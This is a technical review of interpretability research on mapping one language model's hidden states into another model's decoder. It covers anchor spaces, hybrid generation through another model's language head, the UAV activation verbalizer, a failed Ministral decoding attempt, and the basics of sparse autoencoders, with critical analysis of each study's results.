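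Armstrong and colleagues got negative $R^2$ values with rotations. The rotation may have succeeded here because Maiorca first standardized every coordinate, which corrects differences in the average and scale of each axis. Classification accuracy is also a less strict measure than $R^2$.

### No free text so far

None of these experiments uses anchors to decode a large language model's activations into free text. The decoders are classifiers or image autoencoders, and the test on GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma only matches sentences. Moschella lists generation among the tasks where the approach works, but the cross-model generation experiments in this line of work produce images.

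A researcher could try shared anchors with text. Recovering a state in a decoder of width 4,096 without losing directions would require at least 4,096 sufficiently different anchors, with both models' hidden states for each. Those same pairs would be enough to fit a ridge map, which doesn't assume that the two models' spaces are related by a rotation. Anchors save more work when there are many source models and many decoders. Translating between ten models in every direction would take 90 fitted maps but only ten sets of anchor vectors. With one decoder and many source models, anchors save little because each source needs only one small calculation to fit a map.

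Anchors also don't guarantee that information only the source represents will survive. For example, the source might represent a text's topic and whether it looks like a safety test, while the decoder represents topic and formality. If the only anchor that looks like a safety test is also the only formal one, the source will represent an informal safety test as similar to that anchor. The state recovered for the decoder will then indicate formality, and the decoder may describe the text as formal. With many anchors in which the two properties vary independently, this error averages out, but the information about the safety test is lost too.

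## Predicting the next token with another model's language head

Researchers have generated free text with fitted maps, but not yet with anchors. Gorbett and Jana used a fitted map to translate one model's final hidden states into another model's coordinates, then used the second model's language head to choose every token. Some pairs of models produced readable answers, and others produced gibberish.

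### How a hybrid writes text

Gorbett and Jana tested 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They fitted each map on 4,000 examples from either MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, or Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. They paired the tokens by character position and left both models' weights unchanged.

At each step, the hybrid adds the token that the decoder's head scores highest, then runs the source again on the longer text. It generates up to 128 tokens this way. The head gets information about the prompt only from the one vector per token that the source passes on.

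A researcher who only wants the source's next token could use the source's own head. Gorbett and Jana had private classification in mind, which an earlier version of their paper describes at length. A client who wants to keep some texts secret could turn them into vectors with its own model, map the vectors, and send them in encrypted form to a company that wants to keep its classifier secret. Computing on encrypted numbers is slow for a whole network but takes less than a second for a single matrix multiplication. The experiments are useful for interpretability because they test a translation while keeping the decoder's contribution to a minimum.

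### Multiple-choice answers follow the source

On MMLU, each hybrid answered 100 test questions and stopped as soon as it wrote one of the letters A to D. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Source | Decoder's head | Source alone | Decoder alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 42 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
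| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-270M | 58 | 22 | 49 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Llama-3-8B | 22 | 58 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 70 | 21 |

On its own, the smallest Gemma model does no better than guessing, but its language head is right 68 percent of the time when applied to Qwen's states. That knowledge must come from Qwen, because the head has no layers in which to work out an answer. This is good evidence that the output conveys information specific to the source model.

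A single matrix can't learn what Gemma would answer to each new question, even though least squares trains it to return Gemma's states, including those in which Gemma is about to give a wrong answer. It can learn how the two models' states correspond when each is about to write "A", and on a new question it passes on Qwen's choice. Counting how often the hybrid and Qwen choose the same letter would test this more directly than comparing their accuracy, because two systems can both score 68 percent with different mistakes.

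Gorbett and Jana concluded that mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one works much better than the reverse, but much of that difference comes from the choice of baseline. On average, hybrids score 25 points above the decoder's own accuracy when the stronger model is the source, and 35 points below it when the weaker model is the source. The source's own accuracy is the fairer baseline, because a head can't add knowledge that the source lacks. Hybrids fall below that baseline by an average of about 3 points with stronger sources and about 7 with weaker ones.

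Some asymmetry may remain. The 7-point average includes the two hybrids with Gemma as source, whose scores could barely fall because Gemma's own score was already near chance. The other three hybrids with a weaker source lost 6, 10 and 14 points.

These differences are also uncertain because, with 100 questions, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The drop from 70 to 68 is therefore no evidence of a loss. The drop from 58 to 48, when Qwen's head decodes Llama-3-8B's representations, looks more serious, but another table in the paper lists 58 for the same hybrid, which would mean no loss if that figure is right. All the systems answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could detect smaller losses than the standard error suggests.

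Multiple choice is an easy test for a map because the map only has to keep four possible answers apart. Preserving how confident the decoder's head should be is harder. Gorbett and Jana tested this with embedding models, using a classifier trained on one model's vectors to classify another's. When they fitted the map on the classifier's own training texts, accuracy fell by less than 3 points in 15 of 16 cases. They then measured how well the classifier's confidence still separated texts that belonged to the task from unrelated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

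For OpenAI's classifier of question types, this score fell from 0.954 to 0.802 with Cohere's mapped vectors and rose from 0.738 to 0.916 with Qwen's. Such large changes are hard to reconcile with Gorbett and Jana's claim that the map preserves the classifier's confidence structure. However, the starting scores of 0.954 and 0.738 should have been about the same, because both are for OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's own vectors. The measure therefore seems too unstable to show whether a map preserves confidence. Until someone tests this better, a hybrid's top token deserves more trust than the probability attached to it.

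### Ratings of longer answers

To test free-text generation, Gorbett and Jana gave the hybrids 100 Alpaca prompts that they had not used for fitting. Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of GPT-5 rated the answers from 1 to 10 for relevance, quality and helpfulness.

The eleven best pairs of larger models scored between 3.9 and 4.7, and the worst pairs scored between 1.1 and 1.9. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.47 with the head of Llama-3-8B and 4.68 with the head of Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family.

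The larger models scored between about 6.5 and 7.1 on their own. Gorbett and Jana describe the hybrids as retaining 60 to 70 percent of the original quality, but this ratio overstates the quality retained because the lowest possible rating is 1, not 0. Comparing the hybrids with small models shows the loss more clearly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, scored 4.00 with its own head, so even with a good translation, a model with 7 billion parameters writes only a little better than a much smaller one.

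A blind human evaluation of 200 answers gave the same order. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.5 for large models alone, 3.0 for good hybrids, 2.5 for small models alone and 1.1 for poor hybrids. The evaluation included only four hybrids, with 25 answers from each. According to an appendix, the two good hybrids were chosen because the language models rated them above 7, but the paper's table gives their ratings as 4.31 and 4.47. The order may still be right, though it's unclear how the two sets of ratings relate.

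In the published examples, Llama-3-8B with Qwen2.5-14B's head began a sensible answer about dogs' sense of smell but then kept repeating "highly specialized". Olmo-3-7B with Llama-3-8B's head gave reasonable advice about pets but split some words, as in "C at s" and "C a re". Each token the head produces becomes part of the source's next input, so small errors can accumulate. MMLU hardly tests for this, because the hybrid stops at the first letter.

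Free text also makes it harder to tell which model the words reflect. In the good pairs, the hybrid's answers were similar in meaning to those of both original models, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their embeddings. This doesn't show which model the answers reflect, since any two sensible answers to the same request will be similar.

One failed hybrid hints that the decoder can influence the text even without its layers. When Olmo wrote through Gemma-3-12B's head, a reply about camping began "Okay, here's a list of items" before breaking down into dashes. Gemma 3 models often begin their replies like this. The opening may come from the map, which was fitted to turn Olmo's state into Gemma's final state, and at the start of a reply that state favours Gemma's usual opening. A simple check would be to compare the opening with how Olmo begins the same reply on its own.

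### Does tokenizer overlap predict success?

Gorbett and Jana compared tokenizers by Jaccard index and exact match rate. The Jaccard index is the number of tokens two vocabularies share, divided by the number that occur in either. The exact match rate appears to measure how often the two tokenizers produce the same tokens from the same text. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 have a Jaccard index of 0.643 but an exact match rate of 0.925, presumably because most of the tokens they don't share are rare.

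Among the 23 pairs in which both models had at least 4 billion parameters, the language models' ratings had a correlation of 0.898 with the exact match rate and 0.822 with the Jaccard index.

A correlation of 0.898 might suggest that quality rises steadily with the match rate. The individual results look more like two separate clusters. The paper gives scores for 18 of the 23 pairs, and all eleven good hybrids have match rates of at least 0.637. Six of the seven bad ones have match rates of at most 0.238, and no listed pair falls between 0.238 and 0.637. Over all 18 pairs the correlation is about 0.91, but it is only about 0.4 among the good hybrids and about 0.4 among the bad ones. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance. (The table leaves out scores between 2.0 and 3.5, so some of the five missing pairs may lie in that gap.)

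The six pairs with low match rates also all use the head of a Gemma 3 model or of Mistral-7B, and none of the good hybrids uses either, so something about those decoders other than their tokenizers could explain the difference between the two clusters. Pairing a large Gemma model with another large Gemma's head would help to separate the explanations, because the tokenizers would match perfectly, but the 18 pairs don't include such a combination.

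Tokenizer overlap can't fully explain the scores. Mistral-Nemo scored 4.13 through Qwen2.5-14B's head, while Qwen2.5-14B scored only 1.86 through Mistral-Nemo's head, even though the match rate is 0.672 in both directions. This result also conflicts with the idea that mapping from stronger to weaker models works better, since Qwen2.5-14B is the larger of the two.

There are still good reasons to expect tokenizers to matter. If they split words differently, many training pairs match states that predict different tokens. Generation has a similar problem when the source is about to write a long word that is one token in its own vocabulary but several in the decoder's. The head can choose only the first piece, and the source then has to continue from a partial word, split in a way it may rarely have seen in training.

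This would also explain why Gemma heads worked on MMLU. Every vocabulary has tokens for the letters A to D, so a one-letter answer avoids most of the tokenizer mismatch. Qwen2.5-7B got 68 percent right through the smallest Gemma's head, although the two families' tokenizers match only about 23 percent of the time. On Alpaca prompts, however, Qwen3-4B scored 1.68 and 1.31 through the heads of two much larger Gemma models. For longer text, a decoder with the source model's own tokenizer is the sensible first choice, even if the correlation overstates how precisely overlap predicts quality.

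### Why small source models fail

Small source models did poorly even when they shared a tokenizer with the model whose head they used. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.83 through Llama-3-8B's head, although their tokenizers match perfectly. Gorbett and Jana conclude that a small source model lacks the representational capacity for a successful alignment.

The small models' own scores suggest another explanation. Gemma-3-270M scored 3.40 with its own head but 1.03 with Gemma-3-12B's head, again with perfectly matched tokenizers. Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 4.00 to 1.18 with Llama-3-8B's head. The small models' own heads produce much better answers from the same final states, so those states evidently contain enough information for them.

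The loss could come from how the map is fitted. A small model's state predicts a large model's state poorly, so least squares pulls the translated vectors towards the decoder's average, and the words become generic. One could instead train the map so that the decoder's head reproduces the source's next-token probabilities, much as the tuned lens does within one model. This is straightforward when the two models share a tokenizer. If small sources then produced good text, that would mean the fitting target caused the original problem, not the small models' capacity.

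### Zero percent from the middle layers

Gorbett and Jana claim that compatibility is confined to the last one or two layers, based on maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On MMLU, translated states from the early and middle layers gave 0 percent correct answers. Random letters would be right about a quarter of the time, since each question has four options, so the hybrids must have produced few, if any, valid letters. The translated states may still have given the correct letter a higher logit than the other three, and comparing only those four logits would show whether they did.

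The experiment also has a more basic problem. Gorbett and Jana describe sending the translated middle-layer states straight through the decoder's language head, and don't mention running the decoder's remaining layers first. Nor do they report a control in which the decoder's own middle-layer states go through its own head. Even if a state from halfway up Qwen were translated perfectly into one from halfway up Llama, Llama's head was never trained to decode states from that layer.

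The logit lens has the same problem with a model's own earlier layers. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a tool that displays a likely word for each hidden state, uses a blend of the head and the model's input embedding matrix, in proportions that depend on the layer's depth.

Middle layers can still be rich in information. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison on 32 embedding tasks in which intermediate layers often did better than the final one. We therefore can't tell from the score of 0 percent whether the two models' middle layers are incompatible or the head can't decode them.

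A better experiment would insert the translated state at the corresponding layer of the decoder, run the remaining layers, and then apply the head. It would also add the missing control, which is to apply Llama's head directly to Llama's own middle-layer states. The failure of the translated states would be evidence against compatibility if Llama's own states scored well, but the original result would be uninformative if they scored 0 percent. The control results might well vary with depth, because a state three quarters of the way up could already favor a letter.

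Armstrong and colleagues did run the remaining layers after inserting translated states, and their insertions corrected some wrong answers. But they usually blended the translated state with the receiving model's own state:

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\mathrm{dec}} + \alpha f(h_{\mathrm{src}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the translated state completely replaces the original, as in ordinary stitching. On TruthfulQA, the best value of $\alpha$ was typically 0.5. On arithmetic it was almost always 0.25, and on average no answers became correct at 0.8 or above. The receiving model had also read the question and could still use most of its own state.

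These results show that a translated state can usefully change later computation, though it would help to know how often a mismatched state of the same length does so. They don't show that one model's middle layers can replace another's. Complete replacement worked poorly on arithmetic, which is a reason to doubt that they can, even though the maps were fitted on a few hundred questions.

### What a perfect fit would have meant

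Gorbett and Jana thought a poor fit couldn't explain the failure, because the errors they report for their maps are at "machine epsilon", the level of rounding error in a computer's arithmetic. By their account, the middle layers matched perfectly and still didn't transfer.

But such tiny errors more likely reflect the solver's precision than the quality of the fit, because each map has far too few weights to match 1.55 million pairs by flexibility alone. A map fitted to pure noise would explain only about 0.3 percent of the variance. An exact fit is also impossible in practice because the different tokenizers pair some source states with two different decoder states.

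Fits are much looser in practice, as in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments. *NinaXander* (2026) fitted affine maps between the internal states of Pythia and RWKV, a recurrent language model. The maps explained 48.7% of the variance in one direction and 53.5% in the other.

Accepting the tiny errors as reported would also undermine the conclusion. If the maps were exact and stayed exact on new questions, a translated state from Qwen's middle layer would be identical to Llama's own middle-layer state. The score of 0 percent would then be the score Llama gets when its head reads its own middle layer. It would show a limit of the head, even though the two models' middle layers were perfectly compatible.

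If the fit in the last layer were exact, Qwen's translated states would give Llama's own answers and score 58 percent on MMLU. The hybrid scored 68 percent. It could follow Qwen only because the fit was imperfect.

### An output space without shared reasoning?

The last-layer results fit well with the theorem about models that make identical predictions. Final hidden states have to support a linear prediction of the next token, so two capable models with similar predictions and vocabularies plausibly arrange those states in related ways. The relation is close enough for the hybrids to answer multiple-choice questions and, in the better pairs, to produce rough but readable text. The drop in CKA in the last few layers doesn't contradict this, because an affine map can undo stretching.

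Gorbett and Jana are right not to infer from this success that the models reason in the same way. One model could recall the answer to a chemistry question while another worked it out by elimination, and both final states would make "C" the likely next token. A map between those states would work equally well whether or not the models shared the same reasoning.

Their stronger claim, that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers, remains untested. Even a successful transfer between middle layers wouldn't prove that two models reason alike, since the image networks could be stitched together despite relying on different visual cues. But it would give the decoder access to information from before the source has computed its next-token prediction. The final state may keep little of what the source computed in earlier layers, and a language head can express what remains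 only as scores for the next token.

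## Generating descriptions through an adapter and a trained decoder

A language head can only rank next tokens, so answering questions about a source vector in sentences also requires the decoder's other layers. Those layers need the vector in a usable form, and they usually need training to use it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* provides both with UAV, a system that turns one hidden state into soft tokens, puts them before a question, and has the decoder write an answer without seeing the source's text. With Llama-3.1-8B as the source, a smaller decoder from another company did almost as well as Llama itself. Li and colleagues tried something similar with a different decoder, and it failed almost completely.

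### Training in two stages

In UAV's default setup, the source is Llama-3.1-8B and the decoder is Qwen3-4B. The adapter turns one hidden state from layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers into 64 soft tokens. The hidden state has 4,096 entries and each soft token has 2,560, the width of Qwen3-4B. The soft tokens together contain 40 times as many numbers as the hidden state but no more information about the text, because the adapter computes all of them from that one vector.

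In stage one, Qwen stays frozen and only the adapter changes. The goal is for Qwen to reproduce the source's text up to position $i$, where the hidden state came from. With $z_1,\dots,z_{64}$ for the soft tokens and $t_0,\dots,t_i$ for the text, training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}\log p(t_j \mid z_1,\dots,z_{64},\,t_0,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

At each step Qwen receives the correct earlier tokens, not its own predictions. One of the texts describes Bacqueville as a commune in Normandy, in northern France. After "northern", Qwen can predict "France" from the earlier text alone, so that token contributes little to training the adapter, but the name "Bacqueville" has to come from the soft tokens.

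Stage two replaces the text with questions and answers. For Bacqueville, the question is what country "this place" is in, and the answer is "France". Another model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the questions and answers from the texts. For Wikipedia texts, it was instructed to leave out the subject's name so that the decoder couldn't answer from its own memory.

The adapter keeps training in this stage, and the decoder now trains too, through LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

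$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. UAV uses $r = 64$. A 2,560 by 2,560 matrix has about 6.6 million weights, but its $A$ and $B$ together have about 330,000. Across all of Qwen's layers, the $A$ and $B$ matrices have 132 million trainable weights.

Adding a new source model requires training only a new adapter. The decoder and its LoRA weights stay as they were after training with the first source, a setup the paper calls adapter-only transfer. Unlike Meng and colleagues' map, the new adapter doesn't have to reproduce the decoder's own hidden states, so its training doesn't directly penalize information that only the source represents. But it doesn't reward such information either, because every answer comes from the text.

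The texts are 10 to 64 tokens long and come from 17 collections, including Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, news, film reviews, tweets and messages to chatbots. Stage one trains on about 357,000 texts and stage two on about 951,000 question-answer pairs. It is unknown how well the method would work on a long document, where one hidden state may have to summarize thousands of tokens.

### MLP and Q-Former adapters

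UAV's developers compared two kinds of adapter. One was an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which passes the hidden state through one or two nonlinear layers and then uses a single matrix to compute every entry of every soft token. That matrix is so large that the best MLP had 860 million weights, more than a fifth as many as the decoder.

The other was a Q-Former, a design borrowed from systems that connect image encoders to language models. A matrix first turns the hidden state into eight context vectors. The adapter also has 64 query vectors, which it learns during training and which are the same for every input. Each query $q_j$ collects a weighted mixture of what the context vectors contain:

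$$q_j + \sum_{m=1}^{8} a_{jm}v_m, \qquad a_{jm} = \frac{e^{q_j\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{m'} e^{q_j\cdot k_{m'}/\sqrt{d_h}}}$$

The adapter computes $k_m$ and $v_m$, each of length $d_h$, from context vector $m$. The formula leaves out normalization and some projection matrices. The 64 results go through a small nonlinear network and then a second round of the same steps, which produces the soft tokens. Adding a soft token requires only one more query vector. In an MLP, by contrast, going from 64 to 128 soft tokens raised the number of weights from 540 million to over a billion.

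The chosen Q-Former's clearest advantage is its size, 241 million weights. It also reached a validation loss of 1.639, compared with 1.674 for the best MLP, but this is weak evidence that its design is better. The MLPs were trained with different learning rates, and three other Q-Formers with a smaller LoRA had losses of 1.676 to 1.686, about the same as the MLPs. The paper has two tables of word-overlap scores, and the best MLP does better in one while the chosen Q-Former does better in the other.

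The paper recommends using about as many soft tokens as there are tokens in the longest text. But an MLP with 8 soft tokens had a loss of 1.683, slightly better than the 1.688 of an otherwise similar MLP with 64. With 128 soft tokens the loss was 1.741, so using too many seems to increase the loss.

An adapter can be far smaller when a model describes its own activations. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) keeps the model frozen and trains an adapter with a few thousand weights, one per coordinate plus one more. UAV's adapter also has to translate between models, which may partly explain why it is larger. The tasks also differ, because the small adapter learns from vectors already labeled with their topic or concept.

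### Results on Llama's activations

The test consists of 1,500 questions on texts that UAV had not trained on. The questions come from the same 15 collections as the training questions, 100 from each. In total, 700 ask for a fact, 593 ask about matters such as tone or topic, and 207 ask for a summary.

The main measure is BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer. It uses a language model to turn every token into a vector, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and combines the average similarities in both directions. A paraphrase can therefore score well without sharing any words with the reference. The scale seems to put unrelated sentences near zero, since some methods have negative scores. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B's activations:

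| Method | Decoder | Facts | Tone, topic etc. | Summaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.421 | 0.356 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| UAV | Qwen3-4B | 0.402 | 0.353 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| UAV, new adapter only | Qwen3-4B | 0.381 | 0.321 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.408 | 0.348 | 0.317 | 0.370 |
| Activation Oracles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.344 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
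| SelfIE, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.285 | −0.006 | −0.005 | −0.136 |
| Patchscopes, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.322 | 0.016 | −0.009 | −0.147 |

LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a copy of the source model to answer questions about the source model's activations. SelfIE, like Patchscopes, inserts the activation into a prompt without training.

Replacing Llama with Qwen as the decoder lowered the overall score by 0.010 (95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.020), with the loss concentrated in questions about facts. The small loss is impressive because Qwen3-4B is half the size of Llama-3.1-8B, but the comparison mixes the effects of model family and size. On activations from Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size as the Qwen decoder, Qwen scored 0.004 higher than Llama, well within the margin of error.

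The gap between the trained and untrained methods probably overstates how much more information the trained ones recover. BERTScore is higher for answers that match the style of the reference answers, and UAV was trained on almost a million answers in that style, while Patchscopes had no such training.

A score of 0.37 is hard to interpret by itself, so two language models also graded answers against the source text, from 0 to 5. The answers' BERTScores suggest that they came from Qwen3-4B decoding its own activations. On questions about facts, 64 to 70 percent of the answers scored at least 3 for topic, but only 24 to 30 percent did for detail. For summaries, the figures were 8 to 16 percent for topic and 4 to 6 percent for detail. Each grader scored only 50 answers of each kind, but the results suggest that even a model decoding itself often gets the topic right and the details wrong.

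The decoder's descriptions are fluent even when they are wrong. It described a news item about Syria moving its forces out of parts of Lebanon as Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. For a text about Kim Kardashian's magazine covers and another about college football in Michigan, it produced answers about watching the film *Paper Towns*. This looks like a default answer for when the soft tokens carry too little information, and someone without the source text could not recognize it as one.

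### Other source models, decoder sizes and layers

With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, UAV also worked on source models from other families. The overall BERTScore was 0.354 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.369 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.377 for Yi-1.5-34B. The largest source, Yi-1.5-34B, scored highest, but Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the larger Gemma-3-12B, so size isn't the only factor. The differences are small, so the choice of source seems to matter fairly little, at least for short texts.

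The size of the decoder matters more. These are the results for the same Llama activations with four Qwen3 decoders:

| Decoder | Validation loss | Word overlap (F1) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.250 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.294 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.309 | 0.388 |

(The paper's text describes Qwen3-8B as worse than Qwen3-4B on every measure of answer quality, but its table shows it ahead on all of them except BERTScore, where the two are practically equal.)

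Qwen3-14B even scored higher on Llama's activations than Llama itself did, 0.388 against 0.379. The source's hidden states were the same for every decoder, so the improvement must come from the decoding side. A larger decoder may recover more from the soft tokens, or it may be better at guessing what they leave out. For example, if the soft tokens convey only that a text is about a commune in Normandy, any decoder that knows where Normandy is can answer "France". Giving each decoder soft tokens from the wrong text would measure how much of its score comes from guessing typical answers, but not how well it fills in partial information from the right text.

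The paper compared source layers only for Qwen3-4B decoding itself, using layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of 36. Middle and late layers did somewhat better than early ones, and layer 27 had the highest word overlap. These results don't show which layer is best for cross-model decoding, where a late layer might be harder to translate because it is closer to the source model's own vocabulary.

Adapter-only transfer lowered the score for Llama's activations from 0.369 to 0.346. In the other direction, with LoRA weights trained on Llama's activations and a new adapter for Qwen3-4B's, the score was 0.347, slightly above the 0.344 from full training. The fully trained version used an older recipe with a smaller LoRA, so that comparison isn't quite fair. Still, both results suggest that much of what the decoder learns is a general ability to answer questions from soft tokens, which can be reused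 with another source model.

### Removing or scrambling the source's information

A decoder could score well by giving plausible answers and ignoring the soft tokens. The paper checks for this by disabling parts of UAV:

| Version | Adapter | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | untrained |
| Random adapter | random weights | untrained |
| Stage one only | trained to reproduce text | untrained |
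| Mismatched pairs | trained with activations from the wrong texts | trained on the same mismatched pairs |
| LoRA only | none | trained |
| Full UAV | trained | trained |

("Untrained" here means that Qwen had its usual training but no practice with activations.)

The base decoder did poorly, especially on facts, so the answers can't simply be inferred from the questions. A random adapter didn't help, so Qwen doesn't benefit from just any 64 additional vectors. The stage-one adapter helped modestly.

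The LoRA-only version is the most informative, because its decoder has learned how answers usually look but receives nothing from the source model. It did much better than the base decoder on questions about properties such as tone and sentiment. Many reviews are positive or negative in familiar ways, so a standard answer is often close. It remained far behind full UAV on facts and summaries. The mismatched version also removes useful source information, but does so during training. Its adapter and decoder get as much training as in full UAV, but the activations don't help predict the answers, so it can learn only what answers are typical. Full UAV did best on facts and summaries.

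These comparisons show that the answers depend on the particular hidden state, at least when they require details of the text, which is good evidence for the translation claim. But all the facts in the test appear in Llama's input, so the comparisons can't show whether the decoder learned anything from Llama beyond what was in that input. A weak score on sentiment also doesn't mean that Llama fails to represent it, because a standard answer already does well and leaves little room for improvement.

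The control with an untrained source model would be useful here too, because an adapter with 241 million weights might recover some of the text's words even from a copy of Llama with random weights. The difference between the scores with trained and random weights would show how much UAV benefits from what Llama has learned.

### Llama's activations with Ministral as the decoder

Li and colleagues' source model was also Llama-3.1-8B, and their trained decoder was the Ministral-8B that got only about 8 percent of its answers right. They trained it with the LatentQA method and counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers for each kind of fact, all with activations from layer 15:

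| Fact | Llama decoding Llama | Ministral decoding Ministral | Ministral decoding Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 78 | 80 | 0 |
| A food's country | 30 | 52 | 8 |
| An athlete's position | 68 | 60 | 5 |
| An athlete's sport | 83 | 78 | 20 |
| A product's company | 66 | 69 | 5 |
| A star's constellation | 42 | 40 | 8 |

Li and colleagues report 41 to 84 percent for Llama in their own comparison because they use its averages over layers 1 to 15. This difference doesn't change the conclusion.

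The middle column rules out some simple explanations, because it shows that Ministral can learn this task from activations and that the training settings suit it well enough. Ministral could also recall the facts, since it named the right currency 85 percent of the time when it was given the text itself. But it couldn't identify from Llama's hidden states which country, athlete or product the text was about.

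The wrong answers are as fluent as UAV's. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral named Japan as the dish's country of origin. For a text about a battalion in Vietnam, it wrote that a new species of butterfly came from Australia.

### Why one attempt worked and the other failed

The metric can explain some of the contrast. Li and colleagues give no credit for naming Japan instead of Spain, while an otherwise correct sentence would get partial credit under BERTScore. But UAV's results also hold under ROUGE-L, a stricter measure that counts the words two texts share in the same order and is nearly all or nothing for a one-word answer. On UAV's questions about facts, Llama scored 0.295 on its own activations and Qwen3-4B scored 0.265. Qwen kept about 90 percent of Llama's score, while Ministral kept about 12 percent in Li and colleagues' test. A difference in leniency is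 unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The amount of source information can't explain it either, since Ministral received a hidden state for every token and UAV's decoder received only one. The source layers differed (15 and 27), but the choice of layer had only mild effects in UAV's comparison, and Llama decoded its own layer 15 without trouble.

A more likely cause is the missing adapter. Li and colleagues put Llama's hidden states into Ministral unchanged, so Ministral's own weights had to learn the translation. LatentQA normally trains the decoder through LoRA, which is poorly suited to this. If a matrix $M$ could convert Llama's states into Ministral's coordinates, a weight matrix $W$ in Ministral would have to become $WM$, a change of $W(M-I)$. That change generally affects all 4,096 input directions, but LoRA with $r = 64$ can change how $W$ responds to at most 64 of them. Training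 many layers together may make up for some of this, though probably not most of it. UAV's adapter starts with a full matrix, so it doesn't have this limit.

Evidence from single features also suggests that translation between models is the main obstacle. In a small test, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* applied a describing model trained for Gemma to features from Qwen, and a ridge map between the two models' representations was enough to get recognizable descriptions.

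Unlike Ministral, UAV also had a warm-up stage, in which the adapter learned to convey text before any questions were introduced. Leaving this stage out lowered every score, and the drop was larger with the full set of training questions. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* concludes from its own failure that a translation should be trained for what the receiving model can do with it, not just for a close match between vectors. UAV was trained this way, but Li and colleagues also trained Ministral on its answers, so this doesn't explain why their results differ.

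The test domain probably also matters. Li and colleagues trained Ministral on the LatentQA dataset, which includes questions about how an assistant will behave, and then tested it on facts about countries and athletes. Ministral answered questions like those in its training reasonably well from Llama's activations. For example, when an assistant would express itself through metaphors from art and design, Ministral described a creative and artistic manner and mentioned the beauty of patterns. So some translation took place, but it failed on a new kind of text and question.

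UAV was not tested this way, because its test questions come from the same collections as its training questions. This similarity can raise scores. In one experiment, when stage two included no questions about facts, the BERTScore on facts was only 0.143, although the stage-one adapter had already trained on the same kinds of text. Including those questions raised the score to 0.361.

The change of domain can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and Ministral both handled it when decoding their own activations. That task required no translation, whereas Ministral had to learn one for Llama's states from a narrow dataset. The missing adapter and the change of domain may therefore have compounded each other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate and don't claim that cross-model decoding is impossible.

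It would help to separate these causes if Ministral were trained on Llama's activations both with and without an adapter, using either LatentQA or UAV's more varied data in each case. All four versions would answer the same six kinds of questions. If the version with an adapter did well after training only on LatentQA, the translation was the main problem. If it failed but the version with an adapter trained on the varied data succeeded, UAV's good scores would depend heavily on training on the kind of text it later decodes, and a researcher couldn't count on similar scores for unfamiliar kinds of text.

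## Explaining single features with another model's decoder

A hidden state mixes many pieces of information, and a short description can cover only a few of them. Researchers can instead split the hidden state into parts and have a decoder describe one part at a time. In comparisons, a copy of the source model has usually done this better than a different model, largely because the parts don't have to be translated into another model's representations.

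### What a feature is

Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that adding more of a direction strengthens the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A model probably has far more concepts to represent than coordinates, so the directions would have to overlap, and a single coordinate would rarely stand for a single concept.

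A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find these directions. It rewrites each hidden state from one layer as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i w_i$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the $z_i$ to zero. Each remaining $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and the vector $w_i$ is that feature's decoder direction. (Here "decoder" means the second half of the autoencoder, not the decoder model.) Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. One published SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, for hidden states with 4,096 coordinates.

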